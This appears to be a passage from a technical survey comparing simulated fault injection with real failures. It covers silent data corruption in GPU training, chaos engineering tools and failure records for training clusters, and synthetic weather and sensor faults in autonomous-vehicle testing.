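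Production records also support the decision to study recurring defects. All 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues detected at ByteDance came from GPUs that made errors again seconds to days later. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, but its fault returned a month later.

The simulations and the real machines differ most clearly on crashes. None of the 15 real machines crashed when training from scratch. If each had the 16.7% chance of crashing found in the FP16 simulations, all 15 would survive only about 6% of the time. At the BF16 rate of 26.9%, they would all survive about 1% of the time. This comparison is rough because the models, training lengths and possibly the chips were different. But Ma and colleagues ran the whole training job on the defective machine, so no healthy machines diluted the errors, which should have made crashes more likely. The simplest explanation is that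 LLM-PRISM includes many defects that activate more often than typical real ones.

The ByteDance records support this, since some of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested failed as rarely as once in 100 million repeats of the same work. LLM-PRISM's lowest rate is one in 1,000 training steps. A repeat isn't the same as a training step, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the simulations clearly don't cover the rarest defects. The simulation results suggest that such defects would usually do little harm.

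### Errors in the forward and backward passes

In LLM-PRISM, errors in a layer's output or in the gradients for its inputs did the most damage, with crash rates of about 60%, while errors in the weight gradients did little. (Some runs must have held the training phase fixed to produce these figures, although the paper describes it as redrawn at each activation.) LLM-PRISM explains that the GPUs average their weight gradients, which shrinks one GPU's error, whereas the other errors occur before any averaging. This explanation is incomplete because a wrong output on one GPU can change the shared weights only through that GPU's gradients, which are also averaged. A more important difference may be that a wrong output passes through many further calculations and corrupts many gradients, while a wrong weight gradient affects only its own weight.

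Altenbernd and colleagues found almost the opposite for the forward pass. Errors there changed the weights but rarely raised the final loss, while errors in the backward pass often raised it. One reason could be that the researchers corrupted less data, because they flipped bits in only one narrow part of the GPU, whereas a single LLM-PRISM fault can corrupt a whole row of numbers.

In *TrainSDC* (August 2026), Xia and colleagues found that the effect of a forward error depends on where it occurs. Attention compares numbers called queries and keys to decide how much weight each token gives to the others. Errors in queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in most other parts caused a larger jump that then faded. Query and key errors are therefore a plausible cause of the silent degradation reported in LLM-PRISM, and short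 experiments that only look for spikes could miss them.

Errors in the backward pass were harmful almost everywhere. Xia and colleagues attribute this to gradients being small. Small numbers have more zeros among their high exponent bits, so a bit flip is more likely to enlarge them. Multiplying the loss by 2^15 (32,768) before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by the same factor afterwards removed most of the damage when each fault corrupted ten values. Xia and colleagues injected their backward faults into the gradients passed between layers, not the weight gradients, so the result is compatible with LLM-PRISM's.

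In their main tests, Xia and colleagues injected 813 faults into about 814 steps of training. They describe these faults as transient, but at about one per step, they are closer to the effects of a defect with r = 1 than to those of a stray particle. The final loss rose by about 0.02 when each fault produced ten wrong values, and training broke down completely when each produced 100,000.

### What the replay simplifies

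LLM-PRISM gives extra weight to single-bit flips, although it warns that a hardware fault need not appear as one independent flip. It doesn't give the size of this extra weight or justify it. If multi-bit flips are more likely to include a dangerous exponent bit, the extra weight makes the simulated defects too mild. Repeating some runs with each signature weighted by how often it occurred in the simulations would show how much this choice matters. Gate-level results, such as those in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, could also be used to check the weights.

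The tool also simplifies defects by drawing a new bit pattern every time the defect activates. A run can therefore combine a flipped high bit from one simulated defect with a corrupted row from another, as though one GPU had a series of different faults. Real defects vary too, but some have a consistent signature, such as the regularly spaced errors that Lei and colleagues traced to one execution unit. Mixing signatures probably makes the runs more alike than they should be, because a GPU that flips only low mantissa bits might never harm a model, while one that keeps flipping a high exponent bit might always do so.

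Altenbernd and colleagues therefore kept the flipped bit the same throughout each run, and they found damage at lower rates. In 10,000-step runs, a new fault began about every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps, so roughly 3% of steps were faulty. The loss of the 60-million-weight model rose from 3.50 to 3.61, which means about 12% higher perplexity. Each fault wiped out 30 to 40 steps of progress on average. The researchers deliberately picked damaging bits and sensitive calculations, so these figures describe a worse defect than is typical.

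The constant error rate is also unrealistic. Zheng and colleagues found a GPU that made errors only when its inputs fell within certain ranges. Since the numbers in a model change as it learns, such a defect could switch on or off partway through training. One of the machines that Ma and colleagues tested showed no errors for the first 450 steps, after which the model's weights quickly drifted. In tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, nine faulty steps in a row did about as much harm as ten scattered ones, so bursts themselves may matter less than a rise in the error rate during a vulnerable period. A single fixed r cannot reproduce such a rise.

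### Small models and small clusters

Tyagi and colleagues used small models so that they could do thousands of complete runs. In FP16, silent damage was slightly more common in the larger model, where perplexity changed in 13.8% of runs, compared with 11.0% in the smaller one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are tiny compared with current ones.

Model size also affects whether a real defect produces errors. On one machine, Pei and colleagues saw no errors when each token's internal representation had 1,024 numbers, the width of GPT-2 Medium, but saw errors at 2,048. A second machine worked correctly with their standard model but produced NaNs with a wider one. They suggest that larger models keep the chip busier or use faulty circuits that smaller models leave idle. LLM-PRISM can't capture this effect because r is set by hand. The right r for a large model may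 be much higher than for a small one on the same GPU.

Skipping bad steps may also be less effective than LLM-PRISM's results suggest. In LLM-PRISM, the NaN safeguard turned many FP16 crashes into recoveries. But when Pei and colleagues skipped every step with a NaN in real training on the second machine, training still failed after about 1,500 steps, because very large but valid gradients had already damaged the model.

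A larger cluster would dilute moderate errors more, since each GPU contributes a smaller share of the average gradient, but it would not help with extreme ones. An error of 10^38 is still 10^34 after averaging over 10,000 GPUs, and averaging infinity with finite values gives infinity. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that gradient clipping, which shrinks all the gradients when their total size exceeds a limit, multiplies every finite gradient by zero if the total is infinite. One faulty GPU could then waste the work of thousands of others for that step, though nobody has yet tested this on a large cluster.

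### Defences tested against simulated faults

The choice of fault model affects how good a defence appears. Altenbernd and colleagues propose watching for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeating any suspicious step. In their tests, this brought the loss back to its fault-free level for models of up to 1.3 billion weights and slowed training by about 1%. But they switched the fault off during the repeat. A real defect might corrupt the repeated step too, particularly if the same calculation runs on the same broken circuit. Xia and colleagues calculate queries and keys twice and compare the results to detect errors, but a permanent defect could escape this check too by producing the same error both times.

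Tests on real machines have already exposed one such gap. Checksums, a well-known defence for matrix multiplication, compare the sum of the results with a total calculated separately. They did not reliably detect the errors when Ma and colleagues tried them on defective machines. Lei and colleagues had more success at ByteDance, but only after they calculated the checksums from 32-bit intermediate results, because ordinary rounding errors hid the faults in 16-bit results.

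Injected faults can be harder to catch than real ones. Zheng and colleagues tested several detectors on real defective GPUs and on faults they created by altering numbers during training. Watching the loss and the size of the gradients together identified 25% of the defective GPUs, while watching either one alone caught 16% or 17% of the injected faults. Their own system, which replays training on separate groups of GPUs and compares the results, found all the defective GPUs and 91% of the injected faults. These results don't show that real defects are easier to detect in general, because the defective GPUs in the test had all already failed a check or disrupted a training run, which excludes defects that nobody has noticed.

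## Network, machine and GPU failures in computing clusters

A dead network card usually stops a training run, but a defective GPU that produces wrong numbers may never stop it. Engineers imitate failures with chaos engineering tools, which cut connections, kill programs and use up memory on working machines. These tools reproduce crashes well, but they are much less able to reproduce faults in the fast links between GPUs or inside the GPUs themselves, where many of the interruptions in Meta's records began. NVIDIA's own error injection doesn't reproduce these faults, because it changes only what the monitoring software reports.

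### Checking a stated expectation

Chaos engineering means disturbing a running system to check whether its service meets a stated expectation. According to *ReliabilityBench*, it grew out of Netflix's Simian Army, which deliberately caused failures in the company's live systems.

Shopify's *Toxiproxy* (2019) gives a small example from a test environment. A blog keeps its posts in one database and their tags in another. The developers expect that if the tag database fails, readers will still see the posts, but without tags. To check this, they route the blog's connection to the tag database through the Toxiproxy proxy and cut it. The blog returns an error instead of an empty list of tags. The developers can recognise this as a bug because they decided beforehand how the blog should behave without the tag database. They fix the code, and the test passes.

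For a training cluster, the expectation might be that training resumes within ten minutes of losing any one machine.

### What the tools change

Toxiproxy affects only the connections that developers route through it. Chaos Mesh and ChaosBlade, two open-source tools, change the operating system or the software that manages the cluster. Chaos Mesh works with Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines in units called pods.

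| Fault | Tool | What the tool does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Chaos Mesh, ChaosBlade | Adds a rule to Linux's traffic control (tc), which holds packets back before sending them |
| Packet loss | Chaos Mesh | Uses the same system to discard a random share of packets |
| Partition | Chaos Mesh | Blocks traffic between chosen groups of pods |
| Blocked port | ChaosBlade | Adds a firewall rule that discards packets for that port |
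| Slow or dead connection | Toxiproxy | Relays data late, slowly or not at all |
| Crash | Chaos Mesh | Deletes a pod or kills a process |
| Unavailable program | Chaos Mesh | Replaces the pod's program with one that does nothing |
| CPU or memory shortage | Chaos Mesh | Starts extra processes that use up processor time or memory |
| Disk error | Chaos Mesh | Puts a substitute file system in front of the real one, which returns errors or responds late |

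Injected network faults have real effects, even though the hardware stays healthy. ChaosBlade's *blade create network delay* warns that a long delay on a whole network interface can make the machine unreachable until someone restarts it. Chaos Mesh's *Simulate Network Faults* warns that if a fault cuts the connection between the tool's own components, Chaos Mesh can no longer undo it.

The user sets the size of each fault, so the realism of a delay or loss rate depends on what the user knows about real ones. It also depends on where the fault is injected. A Linux module produces the delays, and its manual, *tc-netem(8)*, explains that realistic tests of TCP, the usual protocol for reliable connections, need the module on the incoming side of the receiving machine. Cream's *Implementing Chaos Engineering in K8s* reproduces 2019 code in which Chaos Mesh attached the module to the pod's outgoing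 traffic.

One injected fault can also turn into another. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) used Chaos Mesh to inject faults into a service that ran four copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model. They simulated a memory leak by gradually taking up 8 of a pod's 16 gigabytes of memory. The model's process often ran out of memory and crashed, so memory use fell instead of rising. When they delayed a pod's network traffic by one second, they also delayed the monitoring programs inside it and may have lost some of the measurements needed to diagnose the fault.

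### Traffic that the tools miss

GPUs in large training clusters usually exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA). *Datacenter Traffic Control* (2017) explains that RDMA moves data without using the operating system's network software. The delay and firewall rules of Chaos Mesh and ChaosBlade work inside that software, so they should have no effect on RDMA traffic. An injected one-second delay would slow health checks and other ordinary messages, but the GPUs would still exchange gradients at full speed. An engineer could wrongly conclude that training tolerates a slow network. Measuring whether the training steps became longer would expose the mistake.

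Injecting packet loss also simulates congestion poorly on these networks. RDMA normally requires a network that pauses senders when its buffers fill up, so congestion delays packets rather than dropping them.

NVLink connects the GPUs within a server without using the server's network interfaces. Its failures include mismatched firmware and crashes of the software that manages the links, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Fault injection tools can't simulate either of these by applying rules to a network interface.

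### False error reports in DCGM

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects readings from GPUs, such as temperatures and error counts, and passes them to health checks and other monitoring software. NVIDIA's *Error Injection* describes how to insert false readings into DCGM. In one example, the user enters a count of 99,999 PCIe replays for GPU 0. PCIe is the connection between the GPU and the rest of the server, and a replay means the link had to resend data. The health check then reports more than eight replays a minute and recommends reconnecting the card, although nothing has happened to the card or the link.

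Users can insert false readings of memory errors, overheating and the NVIDIA driver's numbered fault codes (XID codes) in the same way, without causing a fault in the GPU itself. AMD's *ECC Error Injection Testing* describes a similar feature and states that the injected errors are not real and do no harm. NVIDIA nevertheless restricts its feature to isolated test machines and disables it by default, because every program that relies on DCGM could act on the false readings.

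NVIDIA's guide also includes an overheating example that uses a real temperature reading and an artificially low alarm threshold. The user sets the threshold at 50°C and runs a demanding program until the GPU reaches 56°C.

False readings are good for testing what happens after an alarm, such as whether the cluster stops sending new jobs to the machine. The response is worth testing because it can itself do damage. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites an analysis of hundreds of cloud outages in which automated responses caused about 30% of the cascading failures. XID codes are especially useful to fake. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster whose operators relied on these codes as their main way of detecting failures.

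But false readings can't show whether monitoring would detect a real fault or how the fault would affect the job. A real double-bit memory error usually stops the program, but after a false report of one, the program keeps running with correct data until something reacts to the report. If the cluster then shuts the job down in an orderly way and restarts it elsewhere, the measured recovery time is for a planned move rather than a sudden crash.

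### What interrupts large training runs

Meta's 54-day Llama 3 training run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions, and memory errors caused only 72 of them (17.2%). According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, faulty GPUs caused another 30.1%, and hardware as a whole caused about 78%.

A newer record, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), lists 678 interruptions of a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table shows the main causes alongside the closest available injections. It leaves out software bugs, maintenance and causes that account for less than 2% each.

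| Cause | Share | Closest injection | What the injection leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU memory | 22.9% | False error count in DCGM, or a killed process | The damaged memory |
| PCIe devices | 18.0% | False replay count, or a slower PCIe link | Most faults in the devices themselves |
| Kernel faults and system reboots | 11.4% | Forced restart | Whatever made the system fail |
| Timeouts in GPU communication | 9.0% | Frozen process, or a disabled network card | The original cause, which the record doesn't name |
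| Faulty GPU computation | 7.4% | Lower GPU power limit | Errors and crashes, since the GPU only slows down |
| Wrong numbers, including silent data corruption | 5.5% | None among these tools | Everything |
| Network switches and cables | 5.3% | Disabled network card, or traffic rules | Faults in the switch, and RDMA traffic if the tool uses rules |
| Solid-state drives | 4.4% | Disk errors from a substitute file system | The drive's own behaviour |

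Drive failures are among the failures that fault injection tools can simulate more closely. A firmware bug made many of the drives read-only, and a substitute file system can reject writes in much the same way. For GPU memory faults, the largest cause of failures, a tool can produce the alarm or the crash, but not both from one fault.

Chaos engineering tools typically inject network delay and packet loss, which correspond to few of the recorded interruptions. Yu and colleagues point out that these tools come from ordinary cloud computing, where GPU failures matter much less.

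The mix of causes also changes quickly. GPU computation errors fell from the most common cause to the fourth most common after Meta fixed specific problems and isolated faulty GPUs, while PCIe devices rose from almost nothing to 18%. A test suite that copied the Llama 3 percentages would already be out of date. The overall interruption rate also fell, from about 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day in the Llama 3 figures (calculated at eight GPUs per server) to 2.3 in the newer record.

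Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware, but the causes that are clearly hardware add up to only about 65%, so the rest must come from less clear categories such as timeouts and reboots. The record counts interruptions rather than faults, so it lists 37 interruptions from wrong numbers even though only seven machines caused them, and it omits faults that slow training without stopping it.

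### How one slow GPU delays the rest

In synchronous training, every GPU must finish its calculations before the group can combine the gradients and start the next step. The length of a step is therefore roughly

step time = longest calculation time + exchange time

Suppose 1,024 GPUs each take 900 milliseconds for their calculations and 100 milliseconds for the exchange. One GPU then overheats, slows down and takes 1,350 milliseconds.

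| | Healthy step | 1,023 normal GPUs | The slow GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation | 900 ms | 900 ms | 1,350 ms |
| Waiting for others | 0 | 450 ms | 0 |
| Exchange | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Total | 1,000 ms | 1,450 ms | 1,450 ms |

With one slow GPU, the cluster completes 31% fewer steps per hour. Training without that GPU would have reduced computing power by about 0.1%, so the slow GPU slows training far more than a missing one would.

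The table also shows how to find the slow GPU. The normal GPUs spend 550 milliseconds in the communication stage, including the wait, while the slow GPU spends only 100. Salpekar and colleagues' diagnostic tool uses this pattern by looking for GPUs with unusually short communication times, because those GPUs arrive last.

Common GPU readings can fail to show that a GPU has slowed down. In their language-model service, Scheinert and colleagues cut one GPU's power limit from 300 to 150 watts for a minute at a time. The model produced text more slowly, but the GPU's utilization hardly changed. Utilization measures how much of the time a GPU is busy, not how much work it does. They repeated the fault 30 times across three pods and tested 24 automatic methods of finding the cause. The best method ranked the right pod first in 37% of cases, hardly better than the 33% from always naming the same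 pod. A method that was right every time for CPU overload was right only 17% of the time for the slow GPU. Readings of power or clock speed would probably have helped.

### Seven faults in a training job

In *Mycroft*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) injected faults closer to the GPUs. Mycroft is a diagnostic system at ByteDance that records the progress of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. The researchers trained a GPT model on 32 A100 GPUs in four machines. Each test disturbed one machine, except for added network traffic, which affected two.

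| Injected fault | How Mycroft found the source |
| --- | --- |
| Network card shut down | Its GPU stopped before the others in its group |
| Network card's bandwidth limited | Data was ready on the GPU, but the card had not sent it |
| PCIe link slowed | The affected GPU finished last in its group |
| GPU power limited | The affected GPU finished last in its group |
| Extra calculations on the GPUs | The affected GPUs finished last |
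| Extra network traffic | The card had sent the data, but confirmations came late |
| Occasional one-second pauses in NCCL | The affected GPU joined the exchange last |

Mycroft located the source of all seven faults within 13 seconds. Nsight, NVIDIA's standard tool for timing GPU programs, could not identify the faulty machine in either of the two tests that the researchers repeated with it. In one, which limited the network card's bandwidth, Nsight showed every GPU slowing down at almost the same time.

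These faults affect the hardware and software that the gradients pass through, so they avoid the main weakness of the general chaos tools. Deng and colleagues chose them from experience at ByteDance and believe they cover most of the known anomalies there, but don't report how common each kind is. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) gives further support for the first fault, describing frequent failures of network card ports in the training clusters of the company Infrawaves. None of the seven faults disturbs NVLink.

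Real slow faults can be subtler. In one ByteDance job, data exchanges were only occasionally slow. One of the four routes that NCCL used took 75 milliseconds, while the others took 30. Mycroft traced the delay to a single GPU. A power limit is probably easier to find because it slows all of a GPU's calculations for as long as it lasts.

Results from real use are also harder to interpret because, unlike in an injection test, nobody knows the true cause of every failure. In November and December 2024, Mycroft detected 13,221 interruptions at ByteDance and searched for the cause 1,253 times. It narrowed the problem to a single network flow in 705 of these searches, or 56%, but it is not known how many of the answers were correct.

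### Why a killed process is easier to recover from

The simplest way to test recovery is to kill one of the processes that train the model. *FailBench* (2026), which compares fault-tolerant training systems, does this with SIGKILL, a Linux signal that ends a process immediately. Because the process has clearly ended, the training software can stop the others, load the last saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) and start again.

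Chaos Mesh can also send SIGSTOP, which freezes a process without ending it or freeing its memory. The other GPUs wait for it, and at first a frozen process looks the same as a late one. A slow process is harder to detect because it continues to make progress and may never trigger a timeout.

Deng and colleagues chose to have Mycroft raise an alarm when bandwidth falls by 50%, because bandwidth can fall to 80% of normal when a healthy job computes and communicates at the same time. A fault that reduces bandwidth by 20% could therefore go unnoticed.

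Finding the source of a failure is also difficult. In one real failure at ByteDance, a GPU became defective and every process stopped at almost the same moment, without an error message. The job ended ten minutes later, when it reached NCCL's time limit, but engineers couldn't tell from the records which machine was at fault. They needed more than six hours of test training on several machines to reproduce the problem.

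Better diagnosis helps a lot when training stops completely. Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 faults that hung jobs running on hundreds of GPUs each, and their tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. The tool may not do as well on slow GPUs, because a complete stop is much easier to recognize than a slowdown.

Slow faults can also last a long time. *MCCL* (2026) cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion. If the slowdown in the example with 1,024 GPUs lasted that long, the cluster would lose about 22 minutes of training. By comparison, restarting after a crash takes up to 10 minutes even on 100,000 GPUs, according to Salpekar and colleagues, though a crash also wipes out any work since the last checkpoint. An injected slowdown of one minute, as in the tests by Scheinert and colleagues, gives little idea of how much training time a real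 one can waste.

Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, so a 10-minute restart leaves only 44% of the time for training. They restart only the group of GPUs that contains the fault while the other groups continue, which cuts the delay to 3 minutes and raises the share of time spent training to 80%. The 44% may not apply to a cluster as reliable as the one that ran their 32,000-GPU job, because that job's failure rate, scaled up to 100,000 GPUs, would give one failure about every 50 minutes.

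Killing a process also leaves the hardware healthy, so a restart on the same machine always works. Many real failures are like this, but estimates of the share vary widely. *Leto* (2026) cites 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. In the other cases, the fault can return after the restart. Meta's *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a job on about 8,000 GPUs that kept restarting until engineers traced the problem to a faulty network card and moved the job to healthy machines. A recovery test that only kills processes would miss this problem. A more realistic test would make the fault reappear whenever the job returns to the same machine.

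## Simulated weather and sensor faults

Self-driving cars and robots rely on cameras, lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) and position readings, so fog or a broken lens can mislead them even when their computers work perfectly. Injection tools imitate such disturbances by altering the sensor data before it reaches the AI model. (Radiation also comes from the surroundings, but it disturbs the chips.)

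*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes differences between simulated and real sensor readings from differences in how a vehicle moves and how quickly it reacts. A test can reproduce one accurately but not the other. The evidence on simulated images is mixed. A widely used synthetic snow predicts fairly well which models cope with real snow, but the matching synthetic fog does not do the same for real fog. Researchers have published much less evidence on whether injected sensor failures resemble real ones, or whether real machines respond to injected failures as simulated machines do.

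### One fault in AVFI, from camera to collision

AVFI (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) is an early fault injector for self-driving cars, connected to the driving simulator CARLA. CARLA simulates streets, traffic and weather, and sends a camera image to the driving software many times a second. AVFI can alter that image, lidar data, the GPS position or the car's speed reading. It can also delay or drop commands, flip bits, and add noise to the weights of the neural network that drives the car.

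Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing in the road 25 metres ahead. AVFI could imitate mud on the lens as follows:

1. CARLA draws the street as the car's front camera would see it.
2. AVFI intercepts the image, covers the pedestrian with a dark patch and passes the image on.
3. The neural network, which handles both perception and planning, chooses the steering, throttle and brake. It doesn't see the pedestrian, so it doesn't brake.
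4. CARLA moves the car and draws the next image from its new position.
5. If the car hits the pedestrian, AVFI records an accident and the time since the injection.

Step 4 is the main advantage over testing a model on a fixed set of damaged photographs. If the network steers slightly wrong, the camera points slightly off course, and the next image may be harder to interpret, although the car may also recover.

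The outcome depends heavily on how long the patch lasts. The simulation ran at 15 frames per second. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared as soon as the pedestrian becomes visible, it needs 10 metres to stop.

| Patch lasts | Distance travelled meanwhile | Distance left | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 frame | 0.7 m | 24.3 m | Stops with 14.3 m to spare |
| 15 frames | 10 m | 15 m | Stops with 5 m to spare |
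| 30 frames | 20 m | 5 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h |

Jha and colleagues found that traffic violations per kilometre rose significantly when they delayed the network's commands by up to 30 frames (two seconds). Sensor faults lowered the share of completed trips and made results vary more between runs. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they don't compare the altered images with images from a faulty camera.

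### How DriveFI found the dangerous moments

Much of the same team built DriveFI to test two more advanced driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) report that about 5,000 random injections caused no dangerous situations. They give several reasons. New sensor data soon replaces a wrong frame, and the software tracks objects over time, so it doesn't lose track of a car that is missing from one image. The system also combines camera and lidar data, and a controller smooths sudden changes in steering or speed. A wrong command may also do no harm if the road is empty.

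DriveFI therefore looks for moments when the car has little room for error. It defines the safety margin as

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. In one highway example, another car cuts in and δ falls from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashes. With a margin of 20 metres, it might have had time to brake.

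To find such moments, DriveFI first records a golden run. It then uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the parts of the driving system affect one another, to predict the car's speed and direction after each possible fault. If a fault would lower δ from above zero to zero or below, DriveFI runs it in the full simulation.

Each scenario had 2,400 moments and 41 types of fault, giving 98,400 combinations. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days per scenario. DriveFI picked out 561 faults across three scenarios in under four hours, and 460 of them (82%) were dangerous when simulated. They were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 moments.

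The contrast with random injection is less clear than it looks. If at least 460 of the 295,200 combinations are dangerous, 5,000 random draws from that set should include about eight dangerous ones. But many of the random injections were not from that set. They were bit flips in GPU instructions, which the system usually masked. Jha and colleagues also simulated only the faults that DriveFI had selected, so nobody knows how many dangerous faults it missed.

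DriveFI provides little information about faulty sensors, because it changes the outputs of software modules, not the images. For example, it sets the throttle to its maximum or deletes an obstacle. It never selected a wrong classification from the camera alone, presumably because other data would correct it. But fog affects every frame for minutes and degrades the camera and lidar together, so the protections that make a single wrong frame harmless are much less useful against it.

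### Drawing fog and breaking sensors

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known set of artificial image faults. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, including blur, noise, snow, frost and fog, to a standard collection of photographs, each at five levels of severity. A model's score for each corruption is the sum of its error rates at the five levels, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older model. ResNet-50, for instance, made 66% as many errors as AlexNet in fog.

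The final score gives the 15 corruptions equal weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness in terms of how often each corruption occurs in practice, but the benchmark doesn't measure those frequencies. The severity levels are also chosen settings that don't correspond to measured weather. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) explains that benchmarks of this type prioritize controlled variation over physical realism.

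ImageNet-C draws fog as a random cloud pattern over the whole picture. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so simulators for driving usually calculate it from distance. The method that Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use for camera images mixes each pixel with the colour of the fog:

foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour

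Here t is the share of light that gets through. With visibility V and distance d, it is about e^(−3d/V), so 5% remains at the limit of visibility. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, which squares the loss. With 150 metres of visibility, the shares are:

| Distance to object | Light reaching the camera | Lidar signal returning, compared with clear air |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | 67% | 45% |
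| 50 m | 37% | 14% |
| 100 m | 14% | 2% |

Fog also reflects some of the laser light. If that reflection is stronger than the one from the object, the simulator moves the measured point closer to the car, creating a false obstacle. A tool that only blurred the camera image would not reproduce this error.

Synthetic fog lets researchers change the weather while keeping the traffic the same, which they can't do on real roads. *FogDrive* (2026) provides about 660 simulated scenes, each in clear air and at three fog densities. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) added fog, rain, snow and darkness to real street photographs and tested three vehicle detectors under 4,201 combinations of these conditions. The detectors met a common accuracy requirement in 3,007, 2,266 and 489 of the combinations. But in medium fog at the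 darkest setting, the detector that did best overall was the only one that failed. Developers can't rely on weather tests of a different model, because when the researchers used one detector's results to predict where another would pass or fail, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 0.95% when they used the detector's own results.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides 94 fault routines for cameras, lidar and radar, covering broken hardware, poor calibration, software errors and combinations of faults. Each routine has four levels of severity and can last for several consecutive frames. The routines reproduce the symptoms of faults rather than the physical processes that cause them. The paper illustrates them only with example images and scans, and doesn't measure how closely they match the output of failing sensors.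 It also doesn't cover position readings, though it cites an earlier tool that adds noise to satellite positioning and motion sensors or cuts off their output.

### Synthetic weather against real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared simulated and real corruptions directly. They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene and were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. One test used Cityscapes images with ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity, and the other used ACDC, a collection of real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. They then calculated the correlation between the models' scores on the two tests. A correlation of 1 means the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

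| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The other rows make it hard to accept Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the first row, that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather to test robustness. With a correlation of 0.349, scores in synthetic fog account for only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog. The poor result for night is unsurprising, since ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. Synthetic frost, which pastes pictures of ice over the image, predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did, so a high correlation doesn't show that a corruption imitates the right weather. Correlations also can't show whether synthetic snow lowers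 a model's score by as much as real snow does.

Some of the overall correlation may simply reflect that better models do better on every test. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already dealt with this problem in a study of 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. They defined effective robustness as

accuracy on the changed images − accuracy expected from the ordinary test score

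Effective robustness is how much better a model scores on new photographs than its score on the ordinary test would predict. If models that score 80% on the ordinary test usually score 69% on the new photographs, one that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 2 points. Robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test. This is strong evidence against using the average corruption score as a general measure of robustness, but weaker evidence about weather, because ImageNetV2 isn't a collection of bad-weather images. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) later found that carefully selected groups of corruptions predict natural robustness better than the standard sets do.

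Simulated fog that looks more convincing to people may not be better for training object detectors. In a study by Mohamed and Huang, 22 people compared pairs of foggy images and preferred the new method's fog to an older method's in 93% of 440 comparisons. But when Mohamed and Huang trained detectors first on one method's images and then on real fog, the choice of method made no significant difference. People may notice an unnatural colour that has no effect on a detector.

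They also tested detectors on real fog without any training on it. On a scale from 0 to 1, detectors trained only on clear images scored 0.065, those trained on synthetic fog of one density scored 0.063, and those trained on mixed densities scored 0.059. In synthetic fog the order was reversed, so the advantage of training on synthetic fog didn't carry over to real fog. The real images also came from different roads and cameras, which probably explains why all the scores were so low. Testing the same detectors on clear images from those roads would help separate the effect of fog from that of the new location.

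Similarly, automatic realism checks can reject unrealistic images, but a passing result doesn't show that a driving model will make the same mistakes in synthetic snow as in real snow. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a panel of AI models accepted 91.7% of real snow photographs as realistic and 92.5% of synthetic snow images from the best image generators.

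The most useful way to check simulated sensor faults would be to compare them with recordings from sensors that really failed. *S2R-Bench* (2025) partly does this by comparing simulated sensor anomalies and bad weather with real examples collected on roads.

### Black and frozen cameras on a robot

Even a perfect copy of a sensor failure is useful only if the simulated machine responds as a real one would. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes a way to check this for cars by running the same control software in CARLA and on a real road, then comparing steering angles, sideways acceleration and distance from the intended path. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used a search to find camera and lidar faults that made Apollo drive unsafely in simulation, then ran experiments on physical vehicles.

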